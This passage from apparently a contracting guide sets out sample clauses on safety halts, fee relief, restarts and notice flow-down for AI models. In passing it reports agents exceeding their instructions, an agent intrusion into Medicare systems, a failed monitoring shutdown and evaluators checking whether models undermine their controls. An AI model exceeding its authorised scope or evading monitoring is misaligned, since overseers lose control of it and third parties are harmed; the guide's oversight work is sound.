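- The developer applies the halt conditions in its own safety framework and tells the buyer when a model meets one.
- The buyer can leave with a refund if the developer keeps a model running that the buyer considers unsafe.

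A large buyer can go further by paying for its own copy of a model, which the supplier can shut down without affecting other customers. A vendor that runs a downloaded open-weight model for a single customer can also shut it down without affecting others, and in that case the duty to halt belongs in the vendor's contract.

The trigger for a halt should be a fact that the supplier can recognise quickly. One possible source is a scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each technique on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic has committed to beginning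 preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and a contract could require a halt at the same point. But the developer would be scoring its own model, and the scale would miss an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's involvement, because it measures only what attackers could do with a technique.

5. The Supplier shall stop providing a Covered Model to the Buyer, or disable the affected function, as soon as it knows that:
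   - (a) the model is acting outside its authorised scope in the Buyer's systems;
   - (b) the developer has decided that the model's remaining risk is unacceptable under the Framework;
   - (c) monitoring that Schedule 4 requires for an unattended use has failed for more than one hour; or
   - (d) a public authority has ordered the stop.
6. The Supplier shall telephone the Buyer's contact at once and state what it has stopped. It shall not restart the service until it has shown the Buyer that it has dealt with the cause and the Buyer has agreed.
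7. Paragraph 5 does not require the Supplier to stop serving other customers. The Buyer owes no fees for the affected service while the stop lasts.

### The supplier's right to stop

No list of triggers will cover every danger, and the developer may be the first to notice a new danger. *Deployment corrections* recommends that developers make restrictions and shutdowns "an allowable set of actions" in their contracts, so that fear of a customer's claim doesn't delay these actions. The buyer benefits too, because a supplier unsure of its rights may leave an unsafe agent running in the buyer's systems while its lawyers review the contract.

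A supplier to the US government could lose the right to halt if that right appears only in its commercial terms, because the federal clause overrides them, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Asking the agency to put the right in the order is safer.

In return for a broad right to halt, the buyer can ask the supplier to choose the narrowest measure that will work and to give its reasons. However, a supplier may not know all the reasons for a halt. Anthropic reported that the government's letter ordering the suspension of Fable 5 gave no specific details of the national security concern.

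8. The Supplier may restrict or stop a Covered Model if a person named in Schedule 7 reasonably believes that continued use could cause serious harm to anyone ("Safety Halt").
9. The Supplier shall use the least disruptive measure in Schedule 8 that it reasonably believes will work. It may stop the model completely if trying a lesser measure first could cause harm.
10. The Supplier shall give notice before a Safety Halt if it can do so safely and lawfully, and otherwise within two hours after the halt begins. The notice shall state the reason, the functions affected, the expected duration and any model that remains available, as far as the Supplier knows them and may lawfully disclose them.

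### Measures short of a full stop

*Deployment corrections* sorted a developer's options into five groups: limits on who can use a model, how often they can use it, which capabilities and features it has, and what they may use it for, as well as shutting it down completely. It also suggested moving customers back to an earlier model while the developer repairs the current one. The parties can turn this list into a schedule to the contract and discuss in advance how each measure would affect the buyer's work.

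| Measure | What it could mean for the carrier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Only approved customers keep access | The carrier isn't on the list |
| Limit frequency | The supplier caps requests per hour | Demand exceeds the cap in December |
| Limit features | The model accepts less text at a time | Long complaint histories no longer fit |
| Limit tools or autonomy | Agents draft rebookings, and staff approve them | Too few staff are on duty at night |
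| Limit uses | Agents answer questions but don't issue refunds | Refunds pile up |
| Return to an earlier model | The previous version takes over | It has the same fault, or handles the carrier's instructions differently |
| Shut down | All agents stop | The carrier needs its fallback immediately |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company discovers that agents built on its model are stealing trade secrets. It caps requests for everyone except customers it has already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. In another case, a company decides against keeping its approved customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts. A hospital that negotiates a place on an approved list therefore still needs a fallback.

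The paper leaves most of the commercial questions open. Lawyers have since proposed circuit-breaker clauses that address some of them. Squire Patton Boggs recommends that the parties agree on who determines the cause of a failure, who pays for the repair, whether to return to an earlier version and what the customer owes in the meantime. The triggers it proposes include error rates, bias and infringement of other people's rights. These suit a system that a supplier runs for one customer, but a developer will be reluctant to change or halt a model shared by thousands of customers because of one customer's error rate. For a shared model, the breaker should cut off only that customer's connection.

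### When continuity terms punish a prudent halt

*Deployment corrections* asked which common contract terms might discourage a developer from restricting a model. Service-level penalties are an obvious candidate. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, whereas an 18-day halt would reduce availability to 40%. Suppose the carrier's contract imposes a penalty of $5,000 for each day of downtime, on top of fee relief, and 400 other customers have the same terms. An 18-day halt would cost the supplier about $36 million in penalties, even if the halt was wise. The people the model might have harmed may have no contract with the supplier, so harm to them might cost it nothing.

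The pressure grows as customers come to depend on a model. The paper notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. It raises the concern that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of businesses had built into their own services.

Bans on refusal can have a similar effect. GSA's March draft barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies, but it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. Refusals that came from the model's training might therefore have been acceptable. The draft did not protect a separate filter, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 before its return, even though a filter is often the quickest way to deal with a new danger. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI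 Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that when GSA dropped the ban in June, it also replaced the government's licence for "any lawful Government purpose" with one limited to commercially available features.

Private contracts can create the same problem in blander language, such as "the Supplier shall not reduce any functionality during the term". A buyer that worries about excessive refusals can ask for notice and partial fee relief instead. Pullin and colleagues advise government suppliers to record relevant requests that their models decline. The carrier should do the same, because it will need to show how much of its work a new filter blocked.

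### Excusing the halt while keeping fee relief

One solution is to exempt safety halts from service-level penalties but let the buyer keep its fee relief and its right to end the contract. *Deployment corrections* supports much of this. It suggests refunds or credits, as well as exceptions to availability promises so that customers don't push a developer to bring back a dangerous model.

Fee relief still gives the supplier a reason to avoid a halt. In the example with 401 customers, removing the penalties would save the supplier $36 million, but the supplier would still lose more than $47 million in fees. That seems acceptable, because customers wouldn't receive the service those fees cover, and a supplier that charges for each request would lose the same income in any halt. Without fee relief, customers would bear the whole cost of a decision they had no part in. The paper suggests that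 developers could pool some of these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

The more serious objection is that a supplier could stop the service for commercial reasons and call it a safety halt. Suppose serving the carrier costs the supplier $8,000 a day in computing, while the fee is $6,575 a day. The supplier would save more than $1,400 a day by stopping the service, even after returning the whole fee, and the exemption would spare it the penalties.

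A buyer can make this harder by asking for evidence. According to Crowell &amp; Moring, the June draft of the federal clause would have required an agency seeking to recover decommissioning costs to first give the supplier written notice and, in confidence, enough information to understand the agency's finding. A supplier that claims a safety exemption can likewise show the buyer, or an independent expert bound by confidentiality, why it stopped the model.

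If the supplier withdraws a function from the carrier as dangerous but sells the same function to a similar company at a higher price, the carrier also has good reason to doubt the explanation. Different treatment can be legitimate, for example when the other customer has stronger security.

The exemption should cover the halt but not a failure that made it necessary. If the supplier skipped a required test and later had to withdraw the model, the buyer should keep its claim for the skipped test. The supplier then can't reduce what it owes by leaving the model running.

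If a halt lasts a long time, it is better to let the buyer leave the contract than to end the supplier's exemption from penalties after, say, 30 days. If penalties resumed while the model was still unavailable, the supplier would be under pressure to restart an unsafe model on day 30.

11. Downtime caused by a Safety Halt, or by a stop under paragraph 5, does not count towards service-level penalties. This does not affect the Buyer's rights over any earlier breach that made the halt necessary.
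12. During a Safety Halt, the Buyer owes no fees for a function it cannot use. If a function works only in part, the fee for it falls in proportion to the share of the Buyer's tasks that the Supplier blocks.
13. A halt is not a Safety Halt if its main reason is cost, capacity or a commercial dispute. If the Buyer asks, the Supplier shall give an independent expert the evidence for its decision within ten business days.
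14. If the Buyer has been without a use listed in Schedule 4 for 15 days in a row, or 30 days in any year, it may end the affected service at once and recover its prepaid fees.

### Conditions for restarting

A supplier and a buyer need different evidence before they restart a model. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it reported that its new filter blocked the technique behind the government's order in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards. That evidence mattered to the government, but a software company couldn't use it to work out how many of its ordinary debugging requests the filter would block.

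The contract should therefore require the supplier to test for safety and give the buyer time to run its own test on typical tasks. The carrier could keep 300 such tasks, with correct answers, and run them before it switches its agents back on. *Deployment corrections* also recommends involving outside testers and warns that a repair can introduce new faults. For a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, the paper sets an "extremely high bar" for any return and suggests permanent withdrawal if the developer can't find a sound repair. A fixed deadline for restoring the service conflicts with that advice.

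15. Before it ends a Safety Halt, the Supplier shall test whether it has dealt with the cause. It shall give the Buyer a summary of the result and a list of changes to the model, its safeguards and its data retention.
16. The Supplier shall not switch the Buyer's agents back automatically. The Buyer has five business days after its access returns to test the model, and fee relief continues until it resumes use or that period ends, whichever comes first.

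### An 18-day suspension of a $2.4 million service

Suppose the carrier pays its $2.4 million as a flat annual fee and loses the model for 18 days. One day's share of the fee is $2,400,000 ÷ 365, or about $6,575, so the fee relief comes to $118,356.

The contract should specify how to count the days of a suspension. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days if counted to the date the government lifted its controls, but McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19, up to the day access began to return. Fee relief should run until the buyer's own connection works, since each extra day is worth another $6,575.

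Whether $118,356 is enough depends on the carrier's fallback. Assume that doing the agents' work by hand costs $24,000 a day in temporary staff, and that a second supplier's model can do it for $9,000 a day. If the carrier has never tried the second model, connecting and testing it takes ten days and $60,000 of emergency engineering. If the carrier pays $60,000 a year to keep the model ready, it can switch after one day.

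| | Untested fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary staff | $240,000 (10 days) | $24,000 (1 day) |
| Emergency engineering | $60,000 | $0 |
| Second model | $72,000 (8 days) | $153,000 (17 days) |
| Keeping the fallback ready for a year | $0 | $60,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$372,000** | **$237,000** |
| Fee relief | −$118,356 | −$118,356 |
| **Left for the carrier to pay** | **$253,644** | **$118,644** |

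Fee relief covers less than a third of the cost if the fallback is untested, and half if it is ready. Keeping a tested fallback ready costs the carrier $60,000 a year and saves it $195,000 per halt, for a net saving of $135,000 in a year with one such halt. On these figures, the fallback is worth having if the yearly chance of such a halt is above about 31%.

That is a high bar for one model, and a buyer whose staff could do the work by hand for two weeks might reasonably decide against the fallback. But the same fallback helps during ordinary breakdowns and commercial withdrawals, and the table doesn't count customers the carrier loses to competitors during a halt. The whole saving comes in the first ten days, so the fallback would save as much in a 12-day halt as in an 18-day one.

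An earlier model from the same developer is usually the cheapest fallback. It would have worked in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available. It might not work if the developer suspects the older model has the same fault, because *Deployment corrections* allows for withdrawing earlier versions in that situation. A buyer with critical work therefore also needs a second developer's model or a manual process.

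The carrier must also be able to move its work elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* recommends that customers secure the right to export their prompts, test sets and logs, and agree on rates for help with a move. These exports should arrive regularly, perhaps every month, because the supplier's export tool may be offline during a halt. For planned replacements, GSA's March draft called for suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to the old and new models at the same time for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. A buyer could also use this kind of overlap to test its fallback.

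Suppliers may ask the buyer to promise to maintain a fallback, as *Deployment corrections* recommends for critical infrastructure. The carrier can accept this for work that could hurt someone if it stopped, such as medicine deliveries. It should not let the supplier make fee relief depend on the promise, since the supplier provides no service during the halt either way.

### Minimum commitments

Many buyers pay for each request but promise to spend a minimum amount in a year. If the $2.4 million were such a minimum, the supplier wouldn't bill the carrier during the halt, but the carrier could still lose money. A carrier that normally spends at exactly the minimum rate would end the year $118,356 short and have to pay that amount without getting any service for it. The contract should reduce the minimum by one day's share for each day of the halt.

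Moving to the supplier's older model can also cause a shortfall. If that model costs half as much per request, 18 days on it would leave the carrier $59,178 below its minimum. The supplier should reduce the minimum by that amount. The parties should also extend the expiry date of any prepaid credits and lower the spending levels for volume discounts.

A daily share works badly for a seasonal business. If the carrier sends three times its usual number of requests in December, a halt that month affects far more of its spending than one in February. The carrier could ask the supplier to base the reduction on what the carrier spent in the same weeks of the previous year.

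17. For each day of a Protected Stop, a Safety Halt or a stop under paragraph 5, the Buyer's minimum commitment for the affected service falls by 1/365 of the annual amount, or by the Buyer's spending on the same day of the previous year if that is higher. If the Buyer uses a cheaper model from the Supplier instead, the commitment falls by the difference in price.

### Agents caught in the middle of a task

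An agent may have cancelled a delivery but not yet booked a new one when the model stops. The customer's parcel then has no delivery date, and the carrier may not know about it. If another model restarts the task from the beginning, it might issue a second refund.

Whether the agent should finish depends on the reason for the halt. If the supplier is tightening a limit on requests, ten more minutes will do little harm and may prevent hundreds of half-finished bookings. If the agent is exceeding its instructions, the supplier should stop it immediately and let people sort out the bookings. A government order may also leave no time to finish.

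In either case, the carrier needs to know which tasks stopped and what each agent had already done. The federal drafts required AI systems to keep a traceable record of an agent's steps, and suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A private buyer can ask for the same but should also keep its own log, because the supplier's may be hard to reach during a halt. If the carrier gives every refund and booking a unique number, its own systems can reject a duplicate, whichever model sends it.

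Some suppliers will want to redirect an interrupted task to another model automatically. This works for a half-written reply to a customer, but if the first model cancelled a delivery, the second may not have the information that explains why. For tasks that move money or change records, the carrier should have a person check the last completed step before any model continues.

18. When a halt interrupts an agent, the Supplier shall let it finish its current step only if this is lawful and does not add to the risk that caused the halt.
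19. Within two hours, the Supplier shall send the Buyer a list of interrupted tasks, with the last completed step of each. It shall keep the related logs for at least 90 days and make them available during the halt.
20. The Supplier shall not resume or repeat an interrupted task, or pass it to another model, unless Schedule 4 allows this for that use or the Buyer approves it.

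## Carrying the terms through resellers and checking compliance

A buyer that gets a model through another company's product may learn of a problem late or not at all, even with a well-drafted notice clause. The news has to pass through companies that have no obligations to the buyer, and the buyer's own vendor can pass on only what it receives.

### One notice and three links

A clinic might use a note-summarising tool that runs on a model the vendor rents from a cloud host, which gets it from the developer. Suppose the developer confirms at 9am on a Monday that an update makes the model leave some patients' allergies out of its summaries. If each of the three contracts allows 72 hours for a notice, and each company uses all of it, the clinic learns of the fault nine days after the developer confirmed it. If the clinic produces 200 summaries every weekday, it will have produced 1,400 in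 the meantime without checking them for missing allergies.

| Time allowed | Host hears | Vendor hears | Clinic hears | Summaries by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours at each link | Thursday, 9am | Sunday, 9am | Wednesday of week two, 9am | 1,400 |
| Three business days at each link | Thursday, 9am | Tuesday of week two, 9am | Friday of week two, 9am | 1,800 |
| 72 hours for the developer, 24 for each forwarder | Thursday, 9am | Friday, 9am | Saturday, 9am | 1,000 |
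| 72 hours for the developer, four for each forwarder | Thursday, 9am | Thursday, 1pm | Thursday, 5pm | 800 |
| The developer notifies the clinic directly | | | Thursday, 9am | 600 |

A company that only forwards a notice has nothing to investigate, so it doesn't need the developer's 72 hours. Its deadline should run from when the notice arrives, because otherwise an email left unopened on a Sunday adds another day. It should also forward the original text. If a host shortens "omits allergies from some summaries" to "reduced accuracy in some outputs", the clinic won't know to check for missing allergies.

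### What a vendor can promise

Flow-down works only if the companies further up the chain accept the duty. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to federal agencies, said in its comments on the June draft of the US government's clause that they often won't, because the large model providers don't negotiate their standard terms. The draft let a contractor obtain a signed attestation instead. Letson and colleagues considered this a practical alternative in some cases, but the Coalition said that providers don't issue attestations for individual contracts either. A contractor will often learn of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes.

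The vendor could sign the clinic's notice clause anyway. It would then unknowingly break its promise whenever the developer stayed silent. The clinic might recover some money, but it still wouldn't have heard about the allergies.

National Law Review argues that a vendor should answer for the companies it relies on, since it is best placed to check them. The Coalition thinks contractors should answer only for what they control. These positions can be reconciled, because a vendor controls which developer it buys from, what terms it asks for and how quickly it forwards a notice, and the clinic can hold it strictly to those. If the developer gives no notice, a right to end the contract serves the clinic better than a claim against a vendor that didn't know either.

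The Coalition proposed limiting notices to what the contractor knows or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures. A buyer can accept that wording if the contract specifies where the contractor must look and how often. Otherwise, a contractor that never reads the developer's website can claim it couldn't reasonably have known.

### Ways around a developer that will not accept flow-down

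A large hospital group might persuade the developer to sign a *direct undertaking*, a short letter promising to notify the group at the same time as the host. A single clinic is unlikely to get one. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms once with each leading developer and publish a list of those that accept. A purchasing group of clinics could try the same. A clinic could also open a small account with the developer to receive its customer emails, though these may not cover the version of the model that the vendor uses.

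A duty to forward notices is easier to obtain because it puts little burden on the vendor. Before signing, the vendor has to check that its own contracts let it share what it receives.

The most useful term for a small buyer is probably one that requires the vendor to list the models in use and give notice before substituting another. Once the clinic knows the model and version, it can follow the developer's publications itself, even if no company in the chain passes anything on. The June draft required a list, but if the contract set no date, the contractor had 120 days after starting work to supply it, so a clinic could use the tool for that long before learning which models it used. The Coalition also objected that the draft covered every model "made available" to a contractor's staff, including ones that had nothing to do with the contract. Limiting the list to models that handle the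 buyer's requests, or could receive them by redirection, answers that objection.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, criticised the draft for defining a material change as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Software companies and their automated tools may change a system hundreds or thousands of times a day, and any of these changes could in theory qualify. A list of changes also wouldn't necessarily reveal a fault. The association cites the 2021 outage at Fastly, a web content delivery company, which came from a bug that had lain dormant for weeks. It proposed replacing "could affect" with "likely to affect". Buyers would lose little by accepting this wording, since a clinic couldn't read a thousand change reports a day.

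The association also noticed that the draft defined a developer to include anyone who tests a model, so outside security researchers might have owed the same duties as the company that built it. That would discourage the people most likely to find what a developer has missed. A private contract can avoid this by assigning notice duties to whoever controls the model.

### Open-weight models

A vendor that downloads an open-weight model accepts a licence that typically provides the model "as is", and it can't add a notice duty to that licence. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to exclude developers that publish models but host no service. It warned that small developers might otherwise stop publishing, which would leave buyers more dependent on a few large companies with closed models. GSA's September clause ties flow-down to the handling of government data, which should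 spare most of these developers. A separate exemption, from passing on the rules about foreign control, is narrower. According to FedScoop, it covers models whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights, but not those whose developers publish only the weights.

These exclusions are fair to the developers but leave the clinic with nobody to warn it, so the vendor has to do that. The June draft, as Crowell & Moring describe it, defines a system operator as the company that hosts, serves and operates the model. A vendor running a downloaded copy fits that definition. Its contract should make it responsible for testing the model, tracking reports of new flaws and stopping the model when necessary.

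Open weights also make some checks easier. The file stays the same until the vendor replaces it, so a hash recorded in the contract can show whether the vendor still uses the model the clinic approved. The clinic's expert can download the same file and test it without anyone's permission, although that won't test the vendor's filters or instructions.

### Sample wording for a supplier that did not build the model

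These terms add to the opening position for the notice clause and use its definitions.

1. Schedule 9 lists every Covered Model, with its version, developer and host. The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces one. If a developer or host makes the change without warning, the Supplier shall notify the Buyer within 24 hours after learning of it.
2. The Supplier shall forward any safety notice about a Covered Model, unedited, within 24 hours after it arrives, or within four hours if the event is Urgent. A notice arrives when it reaches the Supplier's systems, whether or not anyone has read it.
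3. The Supplier shall check the web pages in Schedule 10 every working day. It shall treat a safety publication about a Covered Model as a notice that arrived that day.
4. The Supplier shall ask each developer and host to accept the duties in this clause, and shall tell the Buyer which duties each has refused.
5. If the Supplier runs a Covered Model from downloaded weights, it shall test and monitor the model itself. Schedule 9 shall include the hash of the file.
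6. If a developer or host fails to disclose an event that would have required notice under this clause, the Buyer may end the affected service without charge.
7. The Supplier shall keep a log of every safety notice it receives and forwards, and shall show it to the Buyer on request.

### Detecting an event that nobody reported

After a year without notices, the clinic can't tell whether there was nothing to report or whether something happened and nobody told it. It can check in several ways, which detect different things.

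| Means | A skipped test or other framework deviation | A weakened safeguard | Misbehaviour elsewhere | Worse results in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit report | No | Only if it is a security control | Rarely | No |
| Review of framework compliance | Yes, for the parts reviewed | Sometimes | Sometimes, through staff interviews | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Sometimes | Within their agreed scope | Within their agreed scope | No |
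| Officer's certificate | If the officer knows | If the officer knows | If the officer knows | No |
| The clinic's own tests | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Watching publications | After someone publishes it | After someone publishes it | After someone publishes it | Rarely |

**Security audits.** The Coalition wanted contractors to be able to rely on documents such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates instead of flow-down. These documents cover information security and related controls, such as who can access a company's systems, so they are useful if the clinic is worried about patient records leaking. But the audits usually don't cover a developer's safety framework, so a developer could skip a test for dangerous capabilities and still receive a clean report.

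A clinic is unlikely to get the right to audit a developer, but it can audit the vendor's log of notices. This takes perhaps an hour and shows whether the vendor forwarded the notices it received.

Once a year, a named officer of the supplier can certify that the company has sent every notice it owed, or list the exceptions. This requires someone at the supplier to check, and a false certificate may give the buyer a legal claim. An honest certificate can still be wrong. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare break-in only when it went back through old agent runs. Before that search, an officer could have truthfully certified that the company knew of no such intrusion. The certificate should therefore state which records the company searched and for what period.

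**Buyers can run their own tests.** Suppose the clinic compares 300 randomly chosen summaries a week with the original notes. The model normally gets 95% right, and the clinic investigates if fewer than 276 are correct. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every two years. If accuracy falls to 90%, the clinic will investigate in about six weeks out of seven, but a fall to 94% will trigger an investigation in only about one week in 16. At two minutes per summary, the check takes ten hours a week. Testing the model on a fixed set of old notes with known answers takes less staff time because software can do most of the scoring. National Law Review points out that worse results may indicate an update that the vendor hasn't disclosed.

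Buyers that use agents need to check actions as well as answers. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final federal clause requires a summary of the steps an agent records and an audit trail that the agency's own software can retrieve. A private buyer with a similar trail could search it every night for actions outside the agent's instructions. The trail would contain only recorded steps and would not explain the model's reasoning.

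Someone at the clinic can spend an hour a month checking published information, including new system cards, public incident databases and regulators' announcements. Incident databases rely largely on press reports, so they rarely include incidents that stayed inside a company. Regulators can sometimes obtain information that customers can't. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. Those are allegations, but a customer can ask whether any of the 80 involved a model it uses. The clinic can also use each publication to check its vendor. If the developer reported a fault in a listed model on 3 March and the vendor's notice arrived on 20 March or never, the vendor has breached its duty to forward.

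### Reviews of whether a developer follows its framework

A framework deviation is the hardest event to detect from outside. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent reviewer could look for one. The reviewer checks only whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

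The paper considers several kinds of reviewers, alone or in combination: accounting, consulting, law and security firms, and specialists in auditing or evaluating AI. A reviewer could apply the framework's text directly, turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or rate how mature the developer's processes are. The paper combines these options into three approaches.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
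|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an evaluation firm | The same, with experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Published policies, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical evidence, such as code and monitoring systems |
| Method | The framework's text as it stands | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
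| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a private summary | A public summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| If the developer falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

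The clinic would learn almost nothing from a minimalist review, because an organisation chart can show who should approve a test but not whether anyone ran it. A large buyer should ask for at least the second approach, and for a place among the "key stakeholders" who receive the private summary. Otherwise it may see nothing, as with Anthropic's yearly outside check.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on audits suggests that employees work more carefully when they expect to be audited. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But staff may censor themselves, and some commitments are hard to measure. Reviews also cost money and take up managers' time, a burden that is greatest for small developers.

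The paper's other main concern is security, since a reviewer may see information that would help a thief or a rival. It cites 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count isn't limited to reviewers, so it doesn't show how risky reviews are. The paper suggests vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a controlled room. For a buyer, the most serious drawback is that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, as could a certificate of compliance that doesn't include the scope and evidence behind it.

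### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026, both companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

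SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. A buyer should give more weight to findings from an evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer for business.

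OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may publicly explain the limits of its work.
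- METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved and can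 propose others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

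METR's work on monitoring at OpenAI may be the most relevant to buyers, because OpenAI's monitoring failed to shut down a training run automatically in September. But the evaluators aren't checking whether customers received their notices, and METR can't tell a clinic whether a fault at Anthropic affected its patients. A buyer can name these evaluators in its notice clause and require the supplier to explain, after each published finding, whether the finding applies to the buyer's service. The buyer should also read what the evaluators say they couldn't examine.

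### A notice drill

None of this helps if nobody at the clinic acts on a warning. A drill twice a year can test whether someone does. The vendor sends a notice, for example on a Saturday morning, reporting that the model may be leaving out allergies. The notice is marked as an exercise so that nobody changes a patient's care because of it. Apart from the vendor, only the contract manager knows the date in advance.

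| Role | What this person does | Sign that the process has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty contact | Calls the vendor on the number in the contract to confirm that the notice is genuine, then starts a log | The only reply is automatic, or nobody opens the notice until Monday |
| Service owner | Finds every site and task that uses the model | Staff mention a use that isn't on the list |
| Clinical lead | Decides whether to stop the tool or have staff check every summary | The lead is away and no deputy has authority |
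| Technical lead | Moves a test account to the fallback and runs sample notes | The fallback password has expired |
| Contract manager | Records the deadlines for updates and any fee relief | Nobody knows when the next update is due |
| Data protection officer | Decides whether the clinic must inform a regulator or patients | The officer hears about it days later |

In a small clinic one person may hold several of these roles, but each role needs a deputy. The clinic should measure the time between the notice's arrival and the clinical lead's decision. If that takes two working days, staff will have used another 400 summaries, and improving the rota would save more time than a clause requiring resellers to forward notices faster.

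Every other drill should begin with a mock press report instead of a notice. Staff then have to find out whether the clinic uses the model, question the vendor and decide what to do before the vendor replies, as they would if a real notice never came.

Problems also show up between drills. The clinic may keep learning of events from the news before its vendor mentions them, or may hear nothing from the vendor in a year when the developer published three reports about a listed model. If staff close every notice with "no action", either the notices are useless or nobody is reading them. The clinic should name a person to fix each failure and repeat the matching step of the drill within a month.

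## Negotiating and enforcing the terms

Suppliers will refuse some of these terms, and a buyer that gets them may still recover little when a supplier breaks one. Some of the suppliers' objections are sound, and a buyer that knows which ones can give up the wording that causes the problem and still keep the notice requirement.

### Why suppliers refuse

A developer that serves thousands of companies with one model will object to a different notice duty for each. The objection is fair for triggers that depend on how a customer uses the model, because the developer would have to check every customer's list of uses before deciding whom to warn. But a fault in a shared model is usually the same for everyone, so the developer can send every customer the same notice. A buyer that deals directly with a developer could therefore accept a standard list of events, and ask for a trigger tied to a particular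 use only from a vendor whose product serves that use.

Suppliers also worry that an early warning will reveal a weakness to attackers. This justifies withholding technical details, as the sample clause allows, but not the warning itself. If a supplier still fears leaks, an auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the flaw and confirm to customers that the interim instructions protect them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe audits as a possible middle way between secrecy, which prevents outside scrutiny, and full disclosure, which can expose a company's technology. An audit takes time, so it can only follow the first notice.

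A listed supplier may object that a private warning about its model would breach Regulation FD, a US rule that stops listed companies from giving important unpublished information to favoured investors before everyone else. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

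The rule is narrower than the argument suggests. eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* covers disclosure to brokers, investment advisers, large fund managers, investment companies, and shareholders who can be expected to trade on the news. These groups would not normally include a parcel carrier, though they might include a bank that uses Claude. Even then, the rule exempts disclosure to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, as the buyer does in the sample notice clause. Writing as a director at the US securities regulator, Gerding (2024) stated in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* that companies may privately tell customers more about an incident than they have filed publicly. His statement has no legal force and concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it would not settle a dispute about a threshold crossing.

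The supplier is right that such news could move its share price. An employee of the buyer who sells the supplier's shares soon after reading a notice may be breaking insider-trading law. An investment firm should therefore send these notices to its operations staff and keep the notices away from its traders.

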